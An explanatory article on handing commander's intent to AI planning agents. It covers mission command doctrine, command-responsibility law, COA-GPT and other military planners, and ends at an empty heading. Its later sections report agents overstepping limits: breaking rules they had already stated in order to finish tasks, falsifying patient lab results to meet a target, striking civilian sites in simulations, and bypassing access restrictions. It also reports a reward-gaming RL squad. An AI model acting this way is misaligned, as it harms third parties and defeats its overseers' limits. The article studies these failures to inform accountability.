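# Delegating commander's intent to AI planning agents, and the limits of command responsibility

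## Commander's intent, mission command and command responsibility

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the end state the commander wants. It lets subordinates keep acting when the plan no longer fits the situation. Commanders have long written these statements for other officers, and some armed forces have now begun to give them to AI planning agents. These systems take an objective and constraints, then use tools and data to produce, compare or revise courses of action with little step-by-step direction. A course of action is a candidate plan for a mission that sets out who does what, where, when and with which means.

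When a plan of this kind leads to an unlawful attack, two older concepts are relevant to who is responsible. Mission command, from military doctrine, concerns how a commander delegates decisions. Command responsibility, from international criminal law, makes a superior liable for failing to prevent or punish the crimes of subordinates. Soldiers and lawyers developed both concepts with human superiors and human subordinates in mind.

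### Mission command

Under mission command, subordinates learn what to achieve and why, and decide for themselves how. The idea goes back to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of the Prussian army at Jena in 1806. The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) traces it to the reformers' realisation that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, promoted a method known as *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics". He held that no plan could be certain beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so he wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders and leave tactical detail to the officers on the spot. He thought that a commander who kept intervening in person took on other people's work, and soon had more than he could do. The German army wrote the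 method into its regulations in 1888, after practising it in three wars.

An exchange of letters from the American Civil War shows the same habit. In April 1864 Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and push as far into the enemy's interior as he could. Grant left Sherman free to do this in his own way, but told him to submit his plan of operations as early as possible. Sherman replied six days later with a plan and restated the purpose in his own words, saying he would keep Johnston too busy to send any part of his command against Grant. Grant could judge from the reply whether Sherman had understood him. A commander who gives an agent a mission and receives courses of action goes through much the same exchange.

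The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2012), which the 2019 manual replaced, dates the Army's preference for this style of command to the 1980s. Under the current definition, mission command lets subordinates make decisions and decentralizes execution as far as is "appropriate to the situation". NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) has commanders describe the "what" without necessarily prescribing the "how".

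NATO's manuals differ on what stays centralised. The 2025 text pairs decentralised execution with "centralized planning", while *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) pairs it with "centralised intent". The wording determines whether subordinates plan or only execute. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process And Mission Command* argues persuasively that mission command is rather empty if only execution passes downward, because execution is decentralised even in the Russian army. Under "centralised intent", the planning that passes to subordinates is also the work a planning agent takes on.

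In the U.S. Army's version, the commander's intent may contain the purpose, the key tasks and the conditions that define the end state. The commander prepares it personally, and anything longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, since soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. Planners develop courses of action from it, and during execution it sets the limits of subordinates' initiative. NATO's 2025 doctrine says the intent "should" respect applicable law and include a clear statement on protecting civilians, and its 2026 planning doctrine uses "must" instead.

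The Army lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Competence was added in the 2019 edition of the doctrine; Small Wars Journal's *Empowering a Mission Command Climate* lists six principles before then. Units do much of this work before an operation starts. Competence comes from training, education and experience, and commanders keep assessing it to judge how far they can rely on a subordinate. Trust must be mutual and builds slowly through shared experience. Subordinates take the initiative more readily when they expect their commander to stand by the outcome. Shared understanding means a common view of the situation, the purpose and the problem. It starts with a common doctrine and professional language, and is lost if it isn't maintained.

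Mission orders emphasise the results a subordinate must attain and leave the method open. Disciplined initiative is the duty to follow the plan until it no longer suits the situation, then to act toward the commander's intent and report when possible. The Army illustrates this with the airborne assault on Sicily in July 1943, when winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy positions they found nearby, and the Germans reported up to ten times their true number. Under the principle of risk acceptance, commanders are expected to reduce hazards where they can and then accept what remains. The Army distinguishes this from gambling, which is risking the force without reasonable information about the outcome.

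*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process And Mission Command* quotes the American strategist John Boyd, who compared the German practice to a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and the superior agrees to leave the subordinate wide freedom over the means. It is doubtful that software can be a party to such a contract. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, nevertheless expect that a soldier could give a machine an objective, an expanded purpose and limitations, as long as its algorithm shared a set of reference points with the soldier. That condition is demanding, because human officers acquire their reference points over years of schooling, exercises and service together.

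Under detailed command, the opposite of mission command, the centre decides how a task is done as well as what the task is. Commanders move between the two. The U.S. Army advises tighter control where many units must synchronise closely, as in an air assault or a river crossing, and looser control in a pursuit. The choice also depends on training, trust, shared understanding, and how much legal and ethical ambiguity there is. Leaders generally give more direction until they are satisfied that a subordinate understands the task and can work within the intent. By those standards, a commander with a newly fielded agent would start close to detailed command.

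Some officers think the Army has oversold mission command. In *The Trouble with Mission Command*, Hill and Niemi (2017) argued that the Army had turned one possible answer to the question of control into the premise of all command. They point out that the Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple worked because nobody inside the formation made independent decisions. They would give each decision to whoever understands the situation best and can still act in time, whether that is a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far from it. They also expect the automation of tactical units to shift meaningful control to higher levels of command. The Army's 2019 definition of mission command partly addresses their criticism by ending with the words "appropriate to the situation".

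### Where courses of action arise

In a large headquarters, the staff drafts the options and the commander chooses. NATO divides planning into seven steps, and the staff first develops courses of action in the third. By then the headquarters has initiated planning and analysed the mission, and the commander has issued planning guidance that contains an initial intent. The staff considers what the adversary might do, then sketches several courses of action. It checks that each is feasible, acceptable (whether the likely gains justify the casualties, collateral effects and other losses), complete, consistent with allied doctrine, distinct from the other options and suited to the mission. The commander reviews the remaining options and can remove some or add others. The last four steps are analysis and wargaming, comparison, the commander's decision and writing the full plan.

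None of the five tests mentions the law. Legal considerations enter planning mainly through the commander's initial guidance, which should cover the applicable legal framework, and the requirement that staff take account of relevant treaties and domestic laws when they develop a course of action.

An agent that drafts options at the third step does the work of a staff, but one that revises the plan during the operation, within limits the commander has set, is closer to a subordinate commander.

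### Command responsibility

The rules that a plan may break come from international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of them matter most to anyone planning an attack:

- Distinction: forces may direct attacks only at combatants, at civilians taking a direct part in hostilities and at military objectives, never at other civilians or at civilian objects.
- Proportionality: forces must not launch an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
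- Precaution: those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise harm to civilians.

A breach of these rules is a crime only if an individual had the required *mens rea*, the mental element of an offence, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Command responsibility then concerns that individual's superior.

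The modern doctrine of command responsibility begins with the trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines in the last year of the Second World War. His troops murdered very large numbers of civilians and prisoners, many of them in Manila. The charge before an American military commission was that he had unlawfully disregarded his duty to control his troops and had thereby permitted their atrocities. It did not allege that he had ordered the killings. Yamashita answered that he had not known of them and that the American advance had broken his communications. The commission sentenced him to death in December 1945.

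The US Supreme Court ruled on the case in February 1946, reviewing the commission's authority to try Yamashita but not the evidence. The majority held that the law of war gave commanders an affirmative duty to take measures within their power and appropriate in the circumstances to protect prisoners and civilians. In a sharp dissent, Justice Frank Murphy wrote that the charge did not allege that Yamashita had taken part in the crimes or known of them, and that American forces had themselves done their best to destroy the control he was accused of failing to exercise. The army hanged Yamashita the same month. Later lawmakers kept the duty and tried to define more precisely what a commander must know before a failure to act becomes criminal.

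Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, of 1977, was the first treaty to do so. Article 86 obliges states to suppress breaches that result from a failure to act when under a duty to do so, and it does not excuse superiors just because a subordinate committed the breach. Under Article 87, states must require commanders to prevent breaches by members of the armed forces under their command and by other persons under their control, and where necessary to suppress and report them. Commanders must also ensure that their troops know their obligations under the Conventions, and must start disciplinary or penal action where appropriate.

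The UN Security Council put a criminal version of command responsibility into the statutes of its tribunals for the former Yugoslavia (1993) and Rwanda (1994). Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, has the most elaborate wording. It separates military commanders from civilian superiors and covers crimes that occur "as a result of" the superior's failure to exercise proper control. Spadaro (2023) points out in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that the Protocol binds states, whereas the statutes deal with the criminal responsibility of individuals. The texts also use different tests of knowledge.

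| Text | What the superior knew | What the superior failed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 86(2) | Knew, or had information that should have enabled the superior to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or going to commit a breach | Take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it |
| Yugoslavia statute, Article 7(3); Rwanda statute, Article 6(3) | Knew or had reason to know that a subordinate was about to commit a crime or had done so | Take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it or punish the perpetrators |
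| Rome Statute, Article 28(a), military commanders | Knew or, in the circumstances, should have known that forces were committing or about to commit crimes | Take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them, or refer them for investigation and prosecution |
| Rome Statute, Article 28(b), other superiors | Knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated, that subordinates were committing or about to commit crimes | The same as for military commanders |

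Behind the variations Spadaro finds the same three elements:

1. A superior–subordinate relationship existed, which courts judge by effective control, the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes of others.
2. The superior knew of a crime that a subordinate had committed or was about to commit, or had the degree of notice that the applicable text treats as enough.
3. The superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

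All three presuppose a crime by a subordinate, since otherwise the superior would have had nothing to prevent or punish. The superior is liable for an omission, while liability for ordering a crime falls under a separate rule. Spadaro observes that prosecutors have often fallen back on command responsibility when they could not prove a leader's direct involvement.

### Three meanings of a commander's responsibility

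Officers and lawyers use "responsibility" to mean at least three things, and people arguing about military AI tend to switch between them. The narrowest meaning is criminal liability for subordinates' crimes, which a court can impose only after proof of the elements above.

Responsible command is the wider duty of commanders to organise, train and supervise their forces so that the law is obeyed. Additional Protocol I includes it in the definition of armed forces, which must be under a command responsible to a party to the conflict for the conduct of its subordinates, and much of Article 87 also concerns this duty. Spadaro describes command responsibility as the criminal-law corollary of this principle. The duty applies before anything has gone wrong, so a commander who sends out untrained troops has neglected it even if they commit no crime. A commander who fields an untested planning agent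 has arguably neglected it too.

Military custom also makes a commander answerable for everything the unit does. A navy may relieve a captain whose ship ran aground while the captain slept, but this is not a criminal conviction. According to a U.S. Army manual, commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, and they remain "solely responsible and accountable" for the actions of their subordinates. "Solely" cannot mean that subordinates bear no responsibility, because the same manual makes them accountable to their commander for how they use delegated authority. Under NATO doctrine, the commander retains responsibility for subordinates' actions while the subordinate "assumes the responsibility for execution". The custom is easiest to understand as an obligation to the next commander in the chain, who need not accept the excuse that a subordinate was carrying out the task.

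The Army also calls commanders "legally and ethically responsible" for their subordinates' failures. That would be too broad as a statement of criminal law, since a subordinate's failure may not involve a crime, and the superior may have had no way of knowing about it. When a defence ministry promises that a human commander will remain responsible for whatever an AI system does, it may be referring only to the custom. The promise does not establish any of the three elements a prosecutor would have to prove.

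Among people, the three senses support one another well enough. Spadaro quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who holds that every layer from commander-in-chief to private contains a responsible human, and that anyone who delegates authority acquires a duty to oversee the person who receives it. A lieutenant who designs an unlawful attack can face trial, and so, in some circumstances, can a captain who knew of it and let it go ahead. Asaro concludes that nobody can delegate this authority to an autonomous weapon, because the weapon is not a responsible agent. His conclusion does not extend to planning agents without further argument, because a planning agent does not fire weapons and a person may approve its plan before anyone acts on it. But a planning agent cannot stand trial either, which leaves open what happens to the share of responsibility that a human delegate would have held.

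## How an AI planning agent turns intent into a course of action

Few armed forces publish how their planning software works, but the U.S. Army has done so for a system called COA-GPT ("COA" is short for "course of action"). Goecks and Waytowich, two scientists at the Army Research Laboratory, built it around GPT-4, a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to write its own). Their paper, *COA-GPT* (2024), includes the system's full instructions and the results of testing its plans in a simulated battle, so readers can see which parts of a human planner's work the agent took over and which stayed with the commander.

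### Inside COA-GPT

A user starts by supplying the mission objective, a terrain description and a list of both sides' forces. In the experiment, the objective was one sentence that called for friendly forces to cross a river from west to east by several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective in the top right corner of the map. The terrain description named four bridges and gave their coordinates. The force list gave every unit a number, a type, a position and a label of friendly or hostile. Some versions of the system also received a satellite image with the forces marked on it.

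This statement of intent falls short of U.S. Army doctrine because it gives a task and an end state but no purpose. A planner could not tell from it why the commander wanted the far bank, or what to try instead if the force could not reach the objective. Neither the statement nor the system's standing instructions set limits on harm to civilians.

Goecks and Waytowich put military doctrine into the text that accompanies each request to GPT-4, a method called in-context learning, instead of retraining the model. The doctrine is only a few lines long and lists six forms of manoeuvre, such as the flank attack and the penetration, along with four offensive tasks and three defensive ones. It mostly names the manoeuvres without explaining how to carry them out, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. A user can change the forces, the terrain or the doctrine by editing the text,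 whereas older learning systems would need retraining.

Under the standing instructions, the model acts as a commander's assistant and must give each friendly unit one command. The command either sends the unit to a point on the map and has it fight any enemy on the way, or has it attack a particular enemy unit.

The model returns a structured file for each course of action, with a name, an overview and a list of commands. The overview has to explain why the plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinct from the other options, criteria close to those NATO staffs apply. Because the same model writes the plan and the explanation, the explanation is not an independent check. Software then converts the file into a map with arrows and a short summary for the user.

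The user picks a plan and types corrections, and the model produces a new version. To keep the experiment consistent, Goecks and Waytowich gave every plan the same two corrections. Under the first, both aviation units were to attack the enemy's aviation unit directly. Under the second, the scout unit was to go alone to one bridge, and the remaining ground units were to split into two groups and advance on the enemy's two artillery units. In the illustrated example, the revised plans followed both instructions. Goecks and Waytowich regard this as following the commander's intent, but corrections that specify which unit goes where are much closer to detailed command. The revised plans show that the model could obey precise instructions, but they are weaker evidence that it could work out what a commander wanted from a purpose alone.

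Once the user approves a final version, the system simulates it repeatedly and reports the results. In NATO's sequence, wargaming comes before the commander's decision. The order matters little in a research tool, but a commander who worked this way would approve a plan before seeing its likely losses.

A plan's score rises by 10 points each time a unit advances over a bridge and by 10 for each enemy unit destroyed. It falls by 10 for each friendly unit lost and by 10 for each retreat over a bridge already crossed. One more advance over a bridge therefore offsets the loss of one friendly unit, and harm to anyone outside the two forces does not change the score.

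### The 2024 experiment

In the test scenario, Operation TigerClaw, an armoured task force attacks across the Thar Thar Wadi to seize an objective beyond it. Goecks and Waytowich ran it in *StarCraft II*, a commercial strategy game, using a custom map and units modified to resemble real ones, such as siege tanks altered to represent Abrams tanks. Sixteen friendly units faced seventeen enemy units. The game's built-in AI moved the defenders to fixed positions at three crossings, where they fired on anything in range, while an enemy aviation unit flew a set patrol.

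The two comparison systems used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. One learned without guidance, while the other, the best earlier method for this scenario, started from a single human demonstration and followed an automatically generated curriculum that took 112,000 simulated battles. A human expert also played the scenario 15 times with a mouse and keyboard.

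For each version of COA-GPT, the researchers generated five plans and simulated each one ten times. With text alone and no corrections, COA-GPT scored higher on average than all the other AI systems. The version that also used the satellite image only matched them at first, but overtook them after human corrections. Corrections made the scores higher and less variable. The best version scored 3.4% below the human expert's average. It took seconds to write a plan, or a few minutes including time for a commander's comments.

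COA-GPT came within a few per cent of the human expert's score, but it lost more friendly units than the other methods, even after corrections. The expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemy units. Each of COA-GPT's units followed its first command for the whole battle, whereas the human and the other systems could adjust throughout. Goecks and Waytowich suspect that this difference caused the higher losses.

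The experiment showed that a general-purpose language model could write workable plans for one small battle against an enemy that did not adapt. Some of the improvement after feedback may have come as much from two well-chosen hints as from any skill at collaboration. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the 3.4% gap is a poor guide to current models.

### The trial at Project Convergence

COA-GPT has since moved from a game to a military exercise, Project Convergence Capstone 6, the Army's largest experiment, held at Fort Irwin in California from 17 to 29 July 2026. In the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the programme manager, Amar Marathe, says that communicating intent clearly to machines across a distributed team of soldiers and systems is a major scientific hurdle.

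To address this, the team worked with the company Hyssos Tech to develop a graphic interface that lets leaders at several levels direct the agents by drawing on a shared map. Commanders should find it easier to show where they want something to happen with a sketch than with typed coordinates. It is less obvious how they would draw a purpose, or the harm they would refuse to cause in pursuing it.

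Researchers can now also swap COA-GPT's components without rebuilding the rest. This is convenient in a laboratory, but in the field it could weaken the trust that the Army expects commanders to build through experience, since the planner they learned to rely on last month may use a different model this month. In its announcement, the laboratory gives no results from the exercise, still calls the system experimental, and leaves the effect of generative AI on the traditional responsibilities of planning staffs to future work.

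### Other ways to build a planner

COA-GPT received a list of the enemy's positions, which a real headquarters has to work out for itself. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), from South Korea, proposes making that task part of the planner. The proposed system follows the usual doctrinal steps from mission analysis to the commander's decision. A language model interprets the operational plan during mission analysis. A separate process assesses the terrain and the enemy's capabilities, then predicts what the enemy will do.

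Park and colleagues warn that an inaccurate prediction there carries over into the friendly plan. Someone investigating a bad plan might therefore find that the error began in another component, before the planner had drafted anything. Park and colleagues would combine learned models with explicit doctrinal rules, partly because it is hard to explain how a purely learned system gets from its data to its output, and military decisions need a justification that others can examine.

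Some newer designs split the drafting among several agents. *IFPV* (2026) describes a planner with four specialised agents (Pathfinder, Analyst, Planner and Validator) that break a commander's intent into sequences of actions for several platforms. The system then tests the plan against a simulated adversary. Mission success was 19.4% higher, and average operational cost 41.7% lower, than when a language model wrote the plan in a single step.

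*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) works on a much smaller scale, with squads of about ten soldiers. The system takes a squad leader's plan from the Tactical Assault Kit, mapping and planning software that U.S. forces use widely, and recreates the situation in a three-dimensional simulation. In one mode it plays the leader's plan back. This worked for a squad moving along a set route and could help a leader estimate movement times, although the simulated soldiers cannot take cover in buildings or call in artillery.

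In the other mode AGAMOTTO searches for a plan of its own by reinforcement learning. Corbett allowed it six hours, roughly the time a squad or platoon has for planning, on a computer costing $4,000 to $5,000. The squad had to destroy an enemy squad in a mock village at Fort Irwin. The main rewards and penalties were:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Enemy squad destroyed | +5 |
| Friendly squad destroyed | −5 |
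| One enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| One friendly soldier killed | −0.50 |
| Decision that moves the squad closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| Decision that moves it farther away | −0.0008 |

Training took 3.8 hours and the rewards levelled off, but the squad killed nobody. Corbett then tried four variations on the settings, and none produced a winning plan. One variation averaged 8.20 points with no kills. That score can only have come from the tiny reward for approaching the enemy, so the agent seems to have pursued its objective in a way nobody wanted. Corbett attributes the failure to the agent settling too early on a plan that was better than similar plans but not the best overall, and concludes that pure reinforcement learning is unlikely to suit tactical planning.

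As a remedy, Corbett proposes starting from the squad leader's own plan. One candidate method, advantage-weighted actor-critic, learns from example actions and gives each a weight of exp(*A*/λ), where *A* is an estimate of how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour in the same situation, and λ controls how strongly the weighting favours better actions. The agent would copy the good parts of the leader's plan and look for improvements elsewhere. Corbett has not yet tested this. If it works, it will be harder to argue that no person designed the resulting plan.

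Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) adapted Palantir's commercial AIP platform to battalion planning in *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, published through Dakota State University. They trained the model further on manuals and military documents, then tested it on scenarios written by senior military professionals. It produced effective plans for some scenarios, but it had trouble interpreting data, gave inconsistent outputs and handled graphics poorly. Inconsistency is a particular problem for delegation, because a commander can't judge how far to rely on a planner unless its work is fairly consistent.

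*Accelerating Decision-Making*, an article in Small Wars Journal, describes a wargame that bears on how commanders should phrase a task. An instructor and two student officers at the Army's Command and General Staff College used a language model to judge the wargame and left the planning to people. For the first course of action, they gave the model a detailed prompt that listed every friendly action, and its verdicts kept favouring the friendly side. For the second, they ran two agents in parallel, giving one the same kind of prompt and the other only the main effort and key tasks. The staff thought the shorter prompt led to far more realistic outcomes. The article concludes that a model with the right documents needs only the commander's intent for the turn.

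This should encourage advocates of mission command. However, the only measure was the staff's sense of realism, and judging a battle is a different task from planning one.

In the third turn of the same wargame, a friendly battalion of three companies tried to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model estimated that the friendly force would end the turn at 75% of its strength and the enemy at 40%, which the staff thought too optimistic. When they asked for its reasoning, the model's output attributed the result to the full air and artillery support available to the battalion. The staff had assumed, without noticing, that this support would have little effect. They reran the turn with weaker support, and the estimate of friendly strength fell to between 55% and 70%. The paper presents this as proof that the original logic was sound. The rerun shows that the estimate responded sensibly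 to the inputs, but without a real battle or an independent simulation for comparison, nobody can tell whether 75% was right.

A related experiment at the college, also published in Small Wars Journal, compared human and AI-aided work on mission analysis. The AI helped most with text-heavy tasks and with filling gaps in expertise, but people were still needed for realism, graphics and final judgment.

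### What the Pentagon has fielded

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the U.S. military, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for a planning system called Thunderforge. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Indo-Pacific Command and European Command would receive it first. Thunderforge combines Scale AI's agents with Anduril's Lattice software and Microsoft's language models. Its promised functions include planning help, decision support and automated workflows.

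Its status is unclear. Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (July 2026) refers to agentic systems "already working" in U.S. combatant commands, but elsewhere describes the latest planning agents as "under development and testing". Two major headquarters seem to have a working prototype, and some of its advertised abilities are not yet available.

The best-known claim about Thunderforge is that it speeds up planning by 36%. The download page for *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an eBook sponsored by Scale AI, applies that figure to strategic and operational planning time as a whole. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news-aggregator item about the same eBook, reports more narrowly that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with output of equal or higher quality, in independent testing by "a leading defense research organization".

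The two versions differ considerably. If mission analysis took a third of the total planning time, cutting it by 36% would shorten the whole process by only 12%. Neither page names the organisation or the people who judged quality, or gives the number of teams. The test may well have been sound, but the vendor's account is the only public evidence so far.

In an Air Force exercise called DASH-2, planners received a list of targets and had to plan attacks on them with the aircraft and weapons available. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, although some of the AI's plans were wrong. The outlet calculated that the AI was 400 times as fast per plan. That speed is an advantage only if someone can find the faulty plans without using up the time saved.

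Army brigades have mostly used AI for planning paperwork. An air assault brigade described in Breaking Defense (2026) found the tools ill-suited to tactical planning, but it could use them to send out a warning order, the first notice of a coming operation, in under half an hour. Its battalions had their defensive plans ready 72 hours early. Officers of the 101st Airborne Division's 3rd Brigade, writing for the Modern War Institute, fed a division's order into an AI tool that extracted tasks, constraints and deadlines. They found this faster and less error-prone than scanning the order by hand, but people still had to validate the essential tasks and judge the assumptions.

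Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced in June 2026, is closer to the use of force. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. Pacific, Southern and European Commands are partners, and the contractors include Lumbra and Palantir, which also supplies the Maven targeting system. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

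Even if that statement is accurate, the network still has considerable influence, because an agent that decides which findings to turn into options has already narrowed the commander's choice. The announcement also promises testing throughout development and fielding, so the launch did not put a finished system into use everywhere. A defence intelligence official outside the programme was less confident about control and told Defense One that tracking the performance of every agent across the department was a major challenge. *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, the Defense One report, adds that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

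### Proposing, ordering and replanning

According to its official description, Agent Network only proposes plans. Other planning agents could issue the orders once a person has approved a plan, or revise the plan while units are carrying it out. The more a commander delegates to an agent, the more the agent does between the last human decision and any resulting harm, which affects whom an investigator would look at first.

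When an agent only proposes plans, a person still chooses one and gives the order. The rule of precaution applies to that person regardless of who or what drafted the plan. Poor options from the agent might explain a bad choice, but the person still made it.

An agent that issues orders after approval also turns the plan into tasks for particular units. In COA-GPT's simulation, software translated the approved plan into commands that the game executed. The user had reviewed a map and a summary, but the units acted on a more detailed file. If that file differed from what the user had reviewed in a real operation, soldiers could carry out something nobody had knowingly approved, and any investigation would have to include whoever built or tested the translation software. Scale AI would keep human approval for operational tasking and require explicit authorisation for escalation or strikes.

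An agent that replans during execution has the most freedom. Scale AI promises "living plans" that take in live intelligence and "essentially self-heal" as events unfold. In its account, the agent proposes revised options very quickly, but the commander still decides. If revisions take effect without a new decision, the commander will have approved an intent and some limits, and may learn of a particular attack only afterwards, much like a superior whose subordinate has used initiative. An investigator would then ask what limits the commander set and how closely anyone supervised the agent.

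Scale AI would already let agents take some time-sensitive steps themselves if they are reversible, such as redirecting surveillance. This distinction is sensible, but a reversible step can have permanent effects. A commander can send a drone back to its old position, but if a strike hit a building while the drone was away, nobody was watching for civilians.

The degree of delegation can vary within a single product. Scale AI proposes an adjustable control over agents' authority, with settings for assistance, recommendations and the coordination of actions that do not involve force. It would give agents more authority in some national operations than in a NATO mission, where several legal systems apply. An investigator would therefore need to know which system produced the plan and which setting was active when the plan changed.

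## Writing intent for an agent rather than a human subordinate

Suppose a commander tells a planning agent to take a bridge by 0600 with few friendly losses. The agent produces two plans and scores each as 100 times the probability of success, minus 2 times the expected number of friendly casualties.

| | Probability of success | Expected friendly casualties | Score | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
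| Plan A | 0.90 | 4 | 82 | 30 |
| Plan B | 0.80 | 6 | 68 | 2 |

In an invented case, Plan A wins by 14 points but includes shelling a civilian water station that the agent has mislabelled as a supply node. The score doesn't count civilian deaths. Such scoring is plausible, since COA-GPT's score also left out harm to anyone outside the two forces.

The commander's sentence would give a human officer little guidance too, because it states a task, a deadline and a preference but no purpose. A competent captain would probably still have asked what the site was before shelling it, and would have understood that "few friendly losses" did not justify any amount of harm to the people living nearby. The commander was relying on that understanding but had not written it down.

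### Limits that nobody writes down

Mission command depends heavily on what officers leave unsaid. John Boyd, quoted in *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, thought the secret of the German system lay in "what's unstated or not communicated to one another". Jensen and Kwon want the Army to build a "living inventory" of the reference points that officers share, so that machines can have them too. Such an inventory could capture much of tactics, but it is less likely to capture limits so obvious that nobody raises them in an exercise.

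Military training also assumes that soldiers have qualities such as common sense, basic morality and the ability to apply general rules to new situations, according to the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom Spadaro cites. Spadaro concludes that armies cannot train autonomous weapons as they train soldiers. Language models are a harder case, because they have learned from a great deal of writing about law and ethics and can often state the relevant rule. Recent experiments suggest that they may still break the rule when it would keep them from finishing a task.

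Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, built 97 workplace scenarios in which an agent could complete its task only by breaking a rule. A payment might lack a second signature, or a lawsuit might require the organisation to keep mailboxes that the agent had been told to delete. In one version of each scenario, the user stated the rule in the instruction. In another, the rule was in an internal document that the task pointed to, and the agent's tools showed which items it covered. The people who could grant an exception were away and unreachable, so the agent could comply only by doing part of the work, stopping and reporting.

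The researchers tested 12 open models, with and without what they call persistence. Persistent agents received instructions to see the task through to completion, and an automated message sent them back to work up to six times if they stopped early. The average rates of violation were:

| Where the rule appeared | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
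| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents had rarely overlooked the rule. In 98.3% of the violations by persistent agents in the document version, the rule had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written out the rule in its reasoning before breaking it. The rates behind the averages ranged from 1.0% for one persistent model to 89.7% for another in the document version, and Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models. Still, armed forces commonly put legal limits in rules of engagement and annexes, separate from the commander's intent. If planning agents behave like these office agents, they will give less weight to limits in an annex than to limits in the intent itself.

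An agent can violate even a prominently stated limit to reach a target. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) put ethical and legal constraints in the agent's standing instructions and then gave it a task with a performance target. They wrote two versions of each of their 40 scenarios. They ordered the agent to reach the target in one version and only made clear how much depended on it in the other. A panel of four language models judged the runs. Intentional violations ranged from none for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% of runs for Grok 4.20, and nine of the 12 models reached 25% or more. Li and colleagues designed the scenarios as a stress test, so these figures do not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

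One of their scenarios closely resembles the bridge case. An agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 in the database qualified. MiniMax-M2.7 overwrote the other 25 patients' laboratory results, on the grounds that they might be data entry errors, and all 25 then passed the screening. A planning agent that can edit its own target list could likewise satisfy a ban on attacking civilian objects by changing how an object is labelled.

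Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, simulated 90 air conflicts. In each, a single model ran six fictional nations for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per nation per turn from a list of 30. The list included diplomacy, attacks on military targets, and strikes on civilian sites such as a hospital and a refugee camp. At least one civilian strike occurred in 16.7% to 66.7% of simulations, depending on the model. The average number of civilian strikes per simulation was 3.47 for LLaMA-3.1, 1.50 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for Gemini-2.5.

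Each simulation allowed up to 252 choices, so civilian strikes were a small share of them, though a single strike could be a war crime. The expected civilian toll per strike on civilian or dual-use sites rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late turns. This is a warning for anyone who wants an agent to keep replanning through a long operation. All three models are now old, and running a country is a different task from planning for a commander.

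Agents have also overstepped on real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models submitted a sensitive form on a real website or bypassed a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. In most cases, the model worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. A summary on a Korean forum for PyTorch users, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), says Anthropic believes some failures might not have happened if the tasks had specified the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries. The company also expects vague tasks to come up daily in real use, so it does not rely on clear wording alone.

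A more serious case arose when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the cyber skills of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without some safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic had already reviewed earlier cyber incidents and identified a recurring problem it called "recklessness", meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

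### Brief-backs, questions and refusals

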